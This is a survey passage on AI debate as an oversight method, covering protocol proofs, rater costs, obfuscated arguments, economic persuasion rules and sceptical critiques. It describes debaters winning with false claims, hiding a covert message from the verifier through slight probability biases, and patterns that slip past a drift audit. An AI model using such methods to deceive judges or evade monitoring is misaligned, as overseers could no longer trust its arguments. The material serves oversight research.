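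### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, doubly-efficient debate, removes this demand on the honest debater. The honest side can win with little more computation than it would need to solve the problem, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The verifier, which applies the rules and consults people, also does little work.

The simplest version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks like drafting a contract, where human raters would see a few disputed sentences, however long the contract.

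Real raters disagree with each other, so the main protocol treats a human judgement as a random draw, as if a person were picked at random and asked. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn and writes a plan for reviewing the studies. One instruction is to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice claims that if people followed the plan, it would return "yes" with probability at least 2/3. Bob disputes this, and they go through the plan step by step.

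1. Alice reports the probability that the step comes out as "yes", given the earlier results that it depends on. For instance, she says that a rater has a 75% chance of finding a clear flaw in a certain study.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two and drops the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43.
3. The step comes out as "yes" if this number is no higher than Alice's probability. Since 0.43 is below 0.75, the study counts as flawed.
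4. Bob either lets the debate continue to the next step or stops it and challenges Alice's probability.
5. If he challenges, the verifier puts the question to a sample of raters. Alice wins if her probability is close to the share who say "yes", and Bob wins if it isn't.
6. If Bob never challenges, the result of the last step decides who wins.

The random numbers keep either debater from choosing the results. As long as one of them picks at random, the combined number is random. The protocol gets the numbers from separate copies of the debaters, so neither side can see the other's number before picking its own. Alice can then cheat only by misreporting a probability, and Bob can catch her by challenging it. He has no reason to challenge an honest report, since the raters would probably confirm it and he would lose.

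Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when her claim is true. When the plan would return "yes" less than a third of the time, an honest Bob limits her probability of winning to at most 2/5. Repeating the debate widens the gap between these two probabilities.

#### How sensitive the plan may be

The proof needs a condition on the plan, because small errors in many steps can add up. Let $M$ be the plan and $O$ the oracle that represents human judgement. The plan is *K-Lipschitz* if, for any other oracle $O'$ and every input $x$,

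$$\left|P[M^{O}(x)=1] - P[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right| < K \cdot \max_z \left|P[O(z)=1] - P[O'(z)=1]\right|.$$

If people's chance of saying "yes" changes by at most one percentage point on every question, the plan's chance of returning "yes" changes by less than $K$ percentage points.

The paper contrasts averaging people's answers with checking whether the number of yeses is odd. Suppose 100 people are certain to answer "no". If each instead had a 1% chance of answering "yes", the expected share of yeses would rise by one percentage point, but the chance of an odd number of yeses would rise from zero to about 43%. A plan that ended by checking for an odd number would have a large $K$, and tiny errors in Alice's reports could decide the debate.

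#### How many people the verifier would have to ask

The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, but it does grow with $K^2$. The published protocol sets $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$ and has the verifier take

$$r = 192\,d^2 \ln 100$$

samples when Bob challenges a step. (The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but the proof works out with natural logarithms.) With $K = 1$, $d$ is 150 and

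$$r = 192 \times 150^2 \times 4.605 \approx 19.9 \text{ million}.$$

At a minute each, the ratings needed to settle one challenge in one debate would take about 166 years of full-time work. With $K = 2$, the verifier would need four times as many ratings.

Some of this is slack in the proof. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a version of the proof that a computer can check, uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those if unsure. But the protocol also requires very accurate probabilities. With $K = 1$, Alice loses a challenge if her probability differs from the raters' by 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. An ordinary opinion poll would need about 1.4 million respondents to reduce its margin of error to half that.

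Developers would therefore have to relax the tolerance or use a model trained to predict the raters' answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such a model will probably be flawed, and they leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some questions wrongly. If the verifier relies on a model, the theorem guarantees only that the verdict agrees with the model.

The debaters need accurate predictions too. In the proof, honest Alice estimates each probability by simulating raters, and for a plan with 1,000 steps she would run about 50 million simulations per step.

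*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also examines how many bits of the debate the verifier must inspect. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, that number must grow at least in proportion to $\log n$, which is very slow. The amount of reading is therefore much less of an obstacle than the number of raters.

### Obfuscated arguments

Another drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice must write out her entire argument in a form people could check. An AI system defending a large piece of software would have to document every part of it and answer every plausible objection. In the 2018 game, the debaters could expand only the part they disagreed about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to recover that advantage, but debates that work this way are vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem, which had already appeared in experiments with human debaters. An obfuscated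 argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, even if one of them knows it exists.

Their example uses the fact that computers can quickly test whether a large number is prime, but have no known fast way to find its factors. Suppose that $x$ is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the square root of $x$, into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false. Bob knows that one is false because he has run the test, but neither he nor Alice can tell which one without factoring $x$.

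Bob can only guess. Each time he picks a range, Alice can split it into ten again, and he has to guess again. After six rounds, the chance that his range still contains the factor is one in a million. In almost every debate he ends up disputing a true claim and loses, so Alice wins with a claim that both debaters know is false.

Doubly-efficient debate blocks this argument because Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and there are far too many.

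### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to show that he is wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
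3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely different combinations of them are. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from Bob's old one in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by the same measure. If she said "about right", she gains and loses nothing.
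5. Alice picks one subclaim and they repeat the process from step 2. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probability.

The game is still zero-sum. The protocol actually draws random answers from Bob's probabilities, but this gives the same payoffs on average.

The rounds count down from $d$ to 0. In round $k$, Alice receives on average

$$r^k \, a_k \,(p'_k - p_k),$$

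where $p_k$ is Bob's old probability and $p'_k$ is the new one. The number $a_k$ is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". She also gets an opening reward of $r^{d+1}$ times the probability that Bob initially gave to her answer. The reward ratio $r$ is $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how strongly a conclusion depends on small errors in its subclaims. Since $k$ counts down, the stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ every round.

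#### Stability

Suppose that each subclaim's answer has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The split is *ρ-stable* if the combined answer then has at most a chance $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. (An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

For example, suppose Alice claims that more than half of twelve trials found a drug effective, and eight did. Her claim is false only if at least two of those eight are wrong. Reversing two of the eight, chosen at random, overturns her claim while casting the least doubt on any single trial. Each of the eight is then wrong with probability 1/4 and her claim is certainly wrong, so $\rho = 4$.

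An argument that fails if any one of its steps fails has a much higher $\rho$. If ten ranges must all be free of factors, $\rho$ is 10, and a proof with 20 necessary steps has a $\rho$ of 20. Prover-estimator debate therefore handles long proofs worst, although Barstad thought that strict rules might work best in mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check the mathematical subclaims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

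#### A small debate in numbers

In the drug debate, Alice truthfully answers "yes". There are only two rounds, one about the twelve trials together and one about a single trial. With $\rho = 4$, the opening reward is weighted 1/16, the first round 1/4, and the last round 1.

An honest Bob gives Alice's answer a probability of 1. She collects 1/16, or 0.0625, and has nothing to correct afterwards.

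Suppose Bob says 0.2 instead. Alice's opening reward drops to 0.0125, and she says his probability is too low. If he then gives truthful probabilities for the trials, they imply a probability of 1 for her claim, and she gains $\tfrac14(1 - 0.2) = 0.2$.

Bob could avoid this by lying about the trials too. To stay consistent with 0.2, he must claim an 80% chance that two of the eight favourable trials are wrong. If he spreads his doubt evenly, he gives each of the eight a probability of $1 - 0.8 \times \tfrac28 = 0.8$. Alice gains nothing in the first round, but she picks one of the eight and again says "too low". The human judge reads the trial and confirms that it was favourable, so Alice gains $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$.

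| Bob's estimates | Opening | First round | Last round | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| False on the claim, truthful on the trials | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| False on both | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

Bob loses least by telling the truth, but only because the stakes grow. If all three rewards had a weight of 1, an honest Bob would give up 1, while a Bob who lied consistently would give up only 0.2 at the opening and 0.2 at the end. Spreading his lie over the trials makes it four times smaller on each one, so the last round has to count four times as much.

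Now take the false claim that $x$ is prime. Bob knows from the test that it is false and gives it a probability of 0, so Alice gets no opening reward. When she lists her ten ranges, he says that exactly one of them contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each range then has a 90% chance of being free of factors. These estimates are consistent with his opening probability of 0, so Alice gains nothing there either. She can pick a range and say that 90% is too low, but if she is guessing, her average gain is

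$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Alice could profit only if she knew something about where the factor is. A flaw that nobody could find helped her in the older game, but in this one it leaves her with less than an honest prover would earn.

#### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up, and her split is $\rho$-stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ by being honest. That is the 0.0625 in the drug debate. And whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff over all questions to

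$$\frac{P[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computation. This second part, which is the soundness guarantee, does not require stability. A true claim that Alice can support only with an unstable argument will be rejected, but an unstable argument does not help her win with a false one. Designers could also use Alice's average payoff to see whether training has worked. If she were right on only 60% of questions, she would average at most about 0.0375 in a game like the drug debate.

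The theorem's weak point is the amount of computation Bob needs. The bound on it contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims, because he has to give a probability for every combination of answers. For the twelve trials that factor is about 69 billion, so the theorem is useful only if Alice splits claims into a few parts at a time.

The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that requires the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it on a question whose answer they did not know. In practice, training would have to find him, and the proof does not show that it will. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

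### Honesty as a dominant strategy

Prover-estimator debate gives a fairly weak guarantee of honesty. Bob's winning strategy against a dishonest Alice depends on how she plays, and it beats her only on average, so she might still lie successfully on a small share of questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that fixes both problems for the same class of arguments.

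Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but now she also states the answer to each one. Bob first checks how easily errors in her answers could overturn the conclusion. If the argument is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities he computes from the structure of the argument, so he never has to work out which of Alice's answers is false. They continue with the chosen subclaim, and at the end a person checks a single subclaim.

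The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, which comes from research on how many questions an algorithm must ask to compute something. A *sensitive block* is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Bob gives each answer $i$ a weight $t_i \geq 0$, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and makes the total as small as he can:

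$$\text{fbs} = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

This minimum equals the $\rho$ of prover-estimator debate. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

In the drug debate, suppose Alice says that eight of the twelve trials were favourable. Every sensitive block contains at least two of those eight, so Bob gives each of them a weight of 1/2, for a total of 4. He then picks one of the eight at random. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least two of the eight answers are lies, so he has at least a 2/8 chance of picking a lie. If she had claimed only seven favourable trials, a single lie could produce a false majority. Each trial would then get a weight of 1, for a total of 7, and Alice would lose if the limit were 4. She would lose for the same reason if she listed ten ranges without factors.

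With a limit of $\rho$ and $d$ levels of splitting, Bob has at least a $\rho^{-d}$ chance of catching a false claim in each debate. For $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$ that is 1/64, so Alice could get away with most lies in a single debate. But an honest Alice who has a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. Over 293 debates, Bob has at least a 99% chance of catching a lie. By comparison, if each split produces twelve subclaims, checking everything would mean checking 1,728 subclaims.

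Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy because each debater's honest strategy succeeds whatever the other does, although Bob's succeeds only with the repetitions. The guarantee holds for every individual question, which matters if debaters lie rarely but on important questions. Li and colleagues also expect training to be more stable with this kind of equilibrium.

#### The limits of treating human judgement as a black box

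Li and colleagues then prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose that every split in an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least $\rho$. A checker that may be wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ then has to ask for at least

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

human judgements. For $\rho = 4$, $d = 3$ and an error rate of 1%, that comes to 63. The count includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say, so he can't avoid the cost by simulating the judge.

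A checker that asks few questions leaves most of the argument unexamined. For any such checker, there is a set of human judgements that it will probably never ask about, and reversing them would reverse the right answer. If it doesn't ask about them, it will give the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one.

This proof treats human judgement as a black box. The checker can ask a question and receive an answer, but it has no information about how people reach their answers or how those answers relate to each other. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires dropping this assumption. In classical complexity theory, much stronger protocols are possible when the verifier can inspect the computation's code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could inspect human judgement this way. They leave open whether some weaker assumption would help. They mention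 a single-prover protocol by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), one version of which assumes that the oracle's answers follow an algebraic pattern.

Barstad's scheme also goes beyond black-box access, since it involves looking for patterns in reviewers' mistakes. He offers no proof that this helps, but the result by Li and colleagues is a reason to try it.

Treating people as a black box also means accepting their answers, so none of these protocols would correct a judge who is misled by Bob's inference in the treatment debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for some human error in a setting where one person checks one model's answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Users of the method must supply upper limits on both rates.

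### What a winning debater can still choose

All these guarantees are about the verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a debater can usually win in many ways, and can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. Suppose that Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which it is, and would also like the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can pick the evidence that the bridge is unsafe that also suggests poor maintenance. Everything she presents may be accurate and the verdict will be right, but the judge may leave with a false belief about the cause of the damage, which nobody debated.

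Holland and colleagues analyse a simple version of this in doubly-efficient debate. Alice wants to convey the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question. She adds a small amount $\Delta$ to every probability she reports if the answer is "yes", and subtracts $\Delta$ if it is "no". Over many steps, slightly more or slightly fewer results come out as "yes", and an observer can infer the hidden answer from the difference.

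As long as the bias $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, an honest Bob almost never has grounds for a challenge, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the plan's chance of returning "yes". With a larger bias, she conveys more information but risks a challenge she would lose. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, until the observer knows the answer.

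With the published constants, this strategy sends a message slowly. For $K = 1$, $\Delta$ must be below 1/2400, so $\Delta^2 T$ takes more than 5.76 million steps to reach 1. After 1,000 steps it is less than 0.0002. But the theorem covers only this one strategy, and it gives only a minimum for how much the strategy conveys. A debater who can choose words and evidence, as in the bridge example, has far more freedom than one who can only adjust probabilities.

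The proposed remedy also lets Bob challenge Alice for drifting in one direction over the last $W$ steps, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. The verifier then compares her reports with human judgements across all of those steps. An honest Alice still wins with probability at least 3/5 when her claim is true, but an Alice who shifts every report by $1/(d\sqrt{W})$ or more wins with probability at most 1/150.

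This can catch a bias that was safe before only if $1/(d\sqrt{W})$ is smaller than $1/(16d)$, which means $W$ must be greater than 256. The verifier has to do the extra work. If each step took 19.9 million ratings, as in an ordinary challenge with $K = 1$, auditing 256 steps would take about 5 billion.

Holland and colleagues present this as a step towards a solution. They argue that simply paying Alice to report accurately might not work, because she could value the hidden message more than the reward. The new challenge also tests only the average drift, so Alice could raise some reports and lower others in a prearranged pattern, keeping the average near zero while still sending her message.

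## The case for fixing in advance which evidence counts

In Holland and colleagues' bridge example, the debater misled the judge just by choosing which accurate evidence to show. Economists studied a simplified version of this problem long before AI debate. In their models, a speaker knows all the facts, can prove only a few of them, and wants the listener to say yes whatever the truth is. The listener has no time to look into the rest. The economists advise the listener to first announce a persuasion rule, which fixes what evidence the speaker has to show.

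The economics paper *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) illustrates the problem with an election among ten voters. If a friend mentions in conversation that three voters support candidate A, a listener will probably take them as typical and expect A to win. If the friend is trying to convince the listener that A will win, the same three names are much weaker evidence, because the friend would have looked for supporters to name. A speaker who knows the listener's rule for which statements are persuasive chooses the statement most likely to succeed under it. The best rule produces the fewest errors, counting both false claims the listener accepts and true claims the listener rejects.

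### Five facts, of which the speaker can prove two

Suppose Alice's claim is true if at least three of five facts favour it. Each fact has an even chance of favouring it, independently of the others, so there are 32 equally likely states of the world, and the claim is true in 16 of them. Alice knows the state and has time to prove any two favourable facts, but she cannot fake one. If she had time to prove three, the listener could demand three and would never make a mistake.

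| What Alice must prove | True states that win | False states that win | Errors out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two facts | 16 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 10 |
| Two neighbouring facts (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5) | 15 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 5 |
| Two facts from 1–3, or both 4 and 5 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 |

Under the loosest rule, Alice wins with a false claim in all ten cases where exactly two facts favour it. Requiring neighbouring facts prevents six of these wins, but it also makes her lose with a true claim when only facts 1, 3 and 5 favour it.

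The last rule avoids that loss by sorting the facts into two groups. By the pigeonhole principle, at least two of any three favourable facts must share a group, so Alice can always prove a true claim. A false claim has at most two favourable facts, and it wins only if both are in the same group. Four pairs of facts meet that condition, three in the group of three and one in the group of two.

Glazer and Rubinstein present all three rules and prove that no rule makes fewer than four errors. The claim is true in the state where only facts 1, 2 and 3 favour it. If the listener accepts at least one pair of these facts, Alice also wins in the false state where only that pair is favourable. If the listener accepts none of the pairs, Alice loses even though her claim is true. Either way, the listener makes a mistake in at least one of these four states.

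The same holds for each of the ten states with exactly three favourable facts. Each false state with two favourable facts turns up in three of these comparisons, because there are three other facts one could add to the pair. So if the listener wrongly rejects $a$ of the three-fact states and wrongly accepts $b$ of the two-fact states,

$$a + 3b \geq 10,$$

and the smallest whole-number total for $a + b$ is 4. Tossing a coin over some of the pairs would not help, since Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that some rule without any randomness is always among the best.

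In this example, the only perfectly sound rule is to reject everything, because for any pair the listener accepts, there is a state in which Alice's claim is false and exactly that pair is favourable. Repeating the debate would not help, because in that state Alice would win with a false claim every time.

Under the best rule, the listener can also infer more from evidence than it literally shows. Proving facts 1 and 4 establishes two favourable facts, just as proving 1 and 2 does. But Alice would have proved two facts from the same group if she could, so if she offers 1 and 4, the listener can conclude that she has no other favourable facts and that her claim is false.

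### Letting the listener check a claim

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), the speaker may claim anything and the listener can check only one of two facts. One example is an employer who wants to hire a candidate whose average performance in two earlier jobs was good, but has time to interview only one of the former employers.

Each candidate has a score from 0 to 1 for performance in each of two jobs, all combinations of scores are equally likely, and the employer wants a total of at least 1. If a candidate only has to show a score above 1/2 in either job, the employer makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Raising the threshold to 2/3 reduces this to a sixth, and no other rule does better. The higher threshold allows for candidates pointing to their better job.

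Some error is again unavoidable, because of what Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle. Suppose that performance is either good or bad and the employer wants only candidates who were good at both jobs. A candidate who was good at only one job can also claim to have been good at both, and will pass if the employer checks that job. The probabilities of a wrong decision for a candidate good at both jobs, one good at only the first, and one good at only the second must add up to at least 1.

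With two facts, however, the listener can always keep the overall error rate to 1/3 or less. Let $\delta$ be the probability that the claim is true. Rejecting every claim gives an error rate of $\delta$. Checking one of the two facts at random catches a false claim at least half the time, so the error rate is at most $(1-\delta)/2$. The smaller of these is at most 1/3 for every $\delta$.

Random checks can also lead to fewer errors than any predictable check. Suppose that a claim is true if at least two of three facts favour it. The speaker names two facts, and the listener checks one of them at random. The listener then errs with probability 3/16, compared with 1/4 under the best rule without randomness. A speaker with only one good fact can't be sure that the listener will check that one. Li and colleagues' protocol uses the same effect when Bob picks a subclaim at random.

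### One speaker or two

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, had earlier asked whether a second speaker helps. They used the same five facts, but each fact that does not favour Alice favours Bob, and each debater can prove only facts on their own side. The listener still has time for only two arguments in total. If Alice makes both, the best rule leaves four errors. If Alice and Bob make one each at the same moment, the minimum rises to five. If Alice goes first and Bob replies, it falls to three, under this rule:

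| Alice proves | Bob wins only if he proves | If he can't, these facts favour Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

Bob's silence makes the difference because it is also evidence. If Alice proves fact 2 and he can't answer with 3 or 5, the listener learns that all three facts favour her, although she proved only one. Three errors remain. Alice wins when only facts 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, favour her, and she loses when only 1, 3 and 5 do.

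Oddly, Alice wins under this rule whether she proves fact 1 and Bob answers with 3 or she proves 3 and he answers with 1. Which of two equally informative arguments is stronger therefore depends on which came first. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this is true of every optimal rule for this problem, so a designer who insisted that order not matter would make the listener less accurate.

People may already judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it had worsened in Bangkok, and the students had to reply with one city where it had improved. Half chose Manila, which is closer to Bangkok than the other options, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, although distance has no bearing on the question. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that this could reflect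 a sensible rule of debate rather than a fallacy, but they say the idea needs more experiments.

### Rules that favour the side with more evidence

Five facts are few enough to work through by hand. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, look for rules that work when each side has thousands of possible arguments. Their judge announces the probability that each debater will win for every pair of arguments the two might submit. They study three classes of game:

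- In *common knowledge debate games*, each debater knows which arguments the other has available, and the judge may have any reason for wanting one of them to win.
- *Common knowledge distinguishing debate games* are a special case in which the debaters look alike beforehand, and the judge has to find out which of them is, for instance, the one with more evidence.
- *Private information distinguishing debate games* pose the same task, but each debater knows only their own arguments.

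In the running example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other. Two economists on opposite sides each submit four cases, and the politician has time to check only those eight. Both economists can easily find four, so the politician can't tell from the cases which side has more support. But the politician could announce a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that fit, even though the length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages.

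Random rules exploit this advantage much more fully. The economist with 32 cases can make 35,960 different sets of four, while the other can make only 70. Suppose that the politician puts all possible submissions in a random order, announces it, and lets the higher-ranked one win. The wrong economist then wins only by holding the highest-ranked set, which has a probability of

$$\frac{70}{35{,}960 + 70} \approx 0.2\%.$$

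If each had submitted one case instead of four, the same rule would have failed 8 times in 40, or 20% of the time.

If the economists know each other's cases, the politician can do better by marking about 0.45% of the possible submissions at random. A marked submission beats an unmarked one, and a coin toss made in advance decides the winner between any two marked submissions. The economist with more evidence will have about 162 marked submissions to choose from on average, and the other will have fewer than one, so the first can almost always find one that beats whatever the second might submit. Heckett and Conitzer show that the error can be as low as 0.0035%.

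If the right side always has at least $m$ arguments and the wrong side at most $n$, then with common knowledge the lowest possible error shrinks faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in $m/n$. With private information, in some games no rule has an error below $n/(2m)$.

Finding the best rule is harder than evaluating one. A computer can calculate a given rule's error in polynomial time in all three classes, but deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so there is no fast general method unless P=NP. Evaluating a rule can still be impractical, because the time is polynomial in the length of a full description of the game. The politician in the example recognises 200 historical periods that the economists can choose from, so the complete rule is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how to handle games that are too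 large to write out.

These rules measure how much evidence each side has, which helps only if the true answer tends to have more. In the treatment debate, Bob is defending the false answer but has 370 recovered patients to cite, while Alice has 330. If each had to submit four recovered patients under a random ranking, Bob would win about 61% of the time. Requiring more patients would increase his advantage.

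### A judge who weighs whatever comes up

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, apply a similar model to AI debate, but with a judge who has no special rule for evidence. Two debaters each give an answer, then take turns revealing one fact about the world at a time, for $N$ rounds. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores the possibility that a debater selected it. A debater scores higher the closer their answer is to the judge's final belief than the opponent's answer is.

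Suppose a debate is about whether a machine is safe, which requires all of its parts to work. If the machine is safe and has three parts, an honest debater with three rounds can show that each part works, whatever the opponent does. Kovařík and Carey prove that honesty wins a debate of $N$ rounds whenever the answer depends on no more than $N$ facts, because either debater can reveal all of them alone.

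This fails if the machine has four working parts, because the honest debater can cover only three before running out of turns, while the opponent talks about things that don't matter. A judge who initially gave each part an even chance of working ends up thinking the machine has a 50% chance of being safe. A judge who expected almost every part to be faulty still thinks the machine is almost certainly unsafe, so in the worst case the debate ends with a completely wrong answer. The claim that the machine is unsafe is much easier to defend when it is true, since one broken part proves it.

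A dishonest debater can also use up the honest one's turns. In one of Kovařík and Carey's constructions, the dishonest debater reveals an unusual fact that seems to settle the question, and the opponent has to use a turn to reveal another that cancels it. Some versions take several turns to answer.

Debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence about the answer. Each debater then starts with their strongest evidence, and the error in the judge's final belief depends only on how much more evidence one side has left unsaid than the other. The judge can sometimes stop early, because later arguments will be weaker than those already made.

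Kovařík and Carey also suggest testing a debate by running it again with the speaking order reversed. If the rewards change a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. This test is meant for a judge who weighs evidence at face value. Under the rule in *Debates and Decisions*, the order matters by design.

### What AI debate would have to provide

To calculate a rule's error, a designer must know what evidence each side might have and how likely it is. Nobody knows this for AI systems arguing about open-ended questions. The debaters may also be able to choose what to argue for. Under the best rule for one speaker, a false claim passes in 4 of 16 states, or 25% of the time. But if Alice can search ten unrelated false claims for one that passes, she will find one about 94% of the time. A low average error therefore gives little protection against an AI system that is trained on the score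 and learns to look for false claims that pass.

The judge also has to keep to the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein find that when there are finitely many states and the listener can only accept or reject, every optimal rule is part of an equilibrium, so the listener has no reason to abandon it after hearing the evidence. This can fail if there is a third option, such as declining to decide. The listener may then do best by threatening to decline after a certain statement, but have no reason to carry out the threat once a speaker makes that statement. Heckett and Conitzer assume that the judge commits to the rule. In AI training, a program could apply the rule and compute the reward, which would remove the temptation to depart from it. A human judge might find it harder to ignore the content of the evidence and reward a speaker based on the length of a country's name.

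Finally, the debaters must not be able to forge evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein rule out lies by assumption. Kovařík and Carey set lies aside because an opponent could point one out and the judge could check and penalise it, but this requires a judge who is able to check. Quotations that a program verifies against a source text come close to being unforgeable evidence.

But a false conclusion can also rest on genuine evidence and a bad inference, as Bob's does in the treatment debate. A persuasion rule could still stop him by accepting an answer only if its defender shows a higher recovery rate among mild patients and among severe patients, which Alice can do and Bob can't. Like Barstad's argument templates, such a rule excludes the faulty step, however convincing it sounds. But whoever writes the rule has to know beforehand that the comparison must take severity into account, which the judge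 in that debate didn't know.

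## The case that no scoring rule can make up for a judge who does not understand

Sceptics think every scoring rule, not just a persuasion rule, depends on what its author already knows. People who do not understand a subject will struggle to write a good rule for judging arguments about it, and may not notice when the rule fails. John Wentworth, who posts on LessWrong as johnswentworth, makes this case in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). Barstad defended his scheme in the comments.

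### A client who does not know what to ask for

Wentworth starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to AI systems to be in the client's position, not knowing what they need, what to ask or which requests make sense. He thinks this will hold them back more than any weakness in the AI. He lists debate among the schemes that try to improve the expert but don't help the client.

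Things can go wrong even if nobody lies. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model produces the kind of text that usually follows such a question on the internet. Researchers inspect its internal workings and correctly report that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their manager trusts the answer, even though it wasn't based on the plan's effects. He expects real failures to be subtler. Trial and error won't fix them, because the client doesn't notice that anything has failed.

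One commenter objected that people routinely and successfully rely on work they couldn't do themselves, since no single person could design an iPhone or an airliner. Wentworth replied that this mostly works when the product is standardised, or when the person in charge could have done any single piece of the work. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, but other doctors have some idea of which treatments should work. Another commenter pointed out that some results are easy to check. People who couldn't build a rocket could still see that astronauts had landed on the Moon and come back. Wentworth accepted most of this, and the commenter agreed with him that alignment research has no such test yet.

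*Can we safely automate alignment research* takes a position in between. It is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments and formal methods, and proposes using that research to help automate conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* responds to the sceptics' worry, which it sums up as "garbage-in, garbage-out", that an AI trained by people who can't do the research will repeat their mistakes. Wentworth advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, because even partial understanding makes a client harder to mislead.

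### Reviewers who do not know that they are wrong

After a quick look at Barstad's scheme, Wentworth objected that it fails if people lack the expertise to answer questions about the steps, or even to realise that they lack it. He saw no way to find out whether the reviewers' answers were correct or whether the system's questions were the right ones.

Node B2 in the treatment example is the inference that B is the better treatment because its overall recovery rate is higher. Asking reviewers how sure they are of this inference may not expose its flaw, because someone who has never come across Simpson's paradox could feel as sure of it as of simple arithmetic.

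Barstad replied that he expects AI systems to find out which people judge which kinds of steps well, and doesn't expect people to know when to trust themselves. He agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", but he thinks their correct judgements are regular too. He makes the same point with a comparison to magicians, whose tricks fail under strict enough rules.

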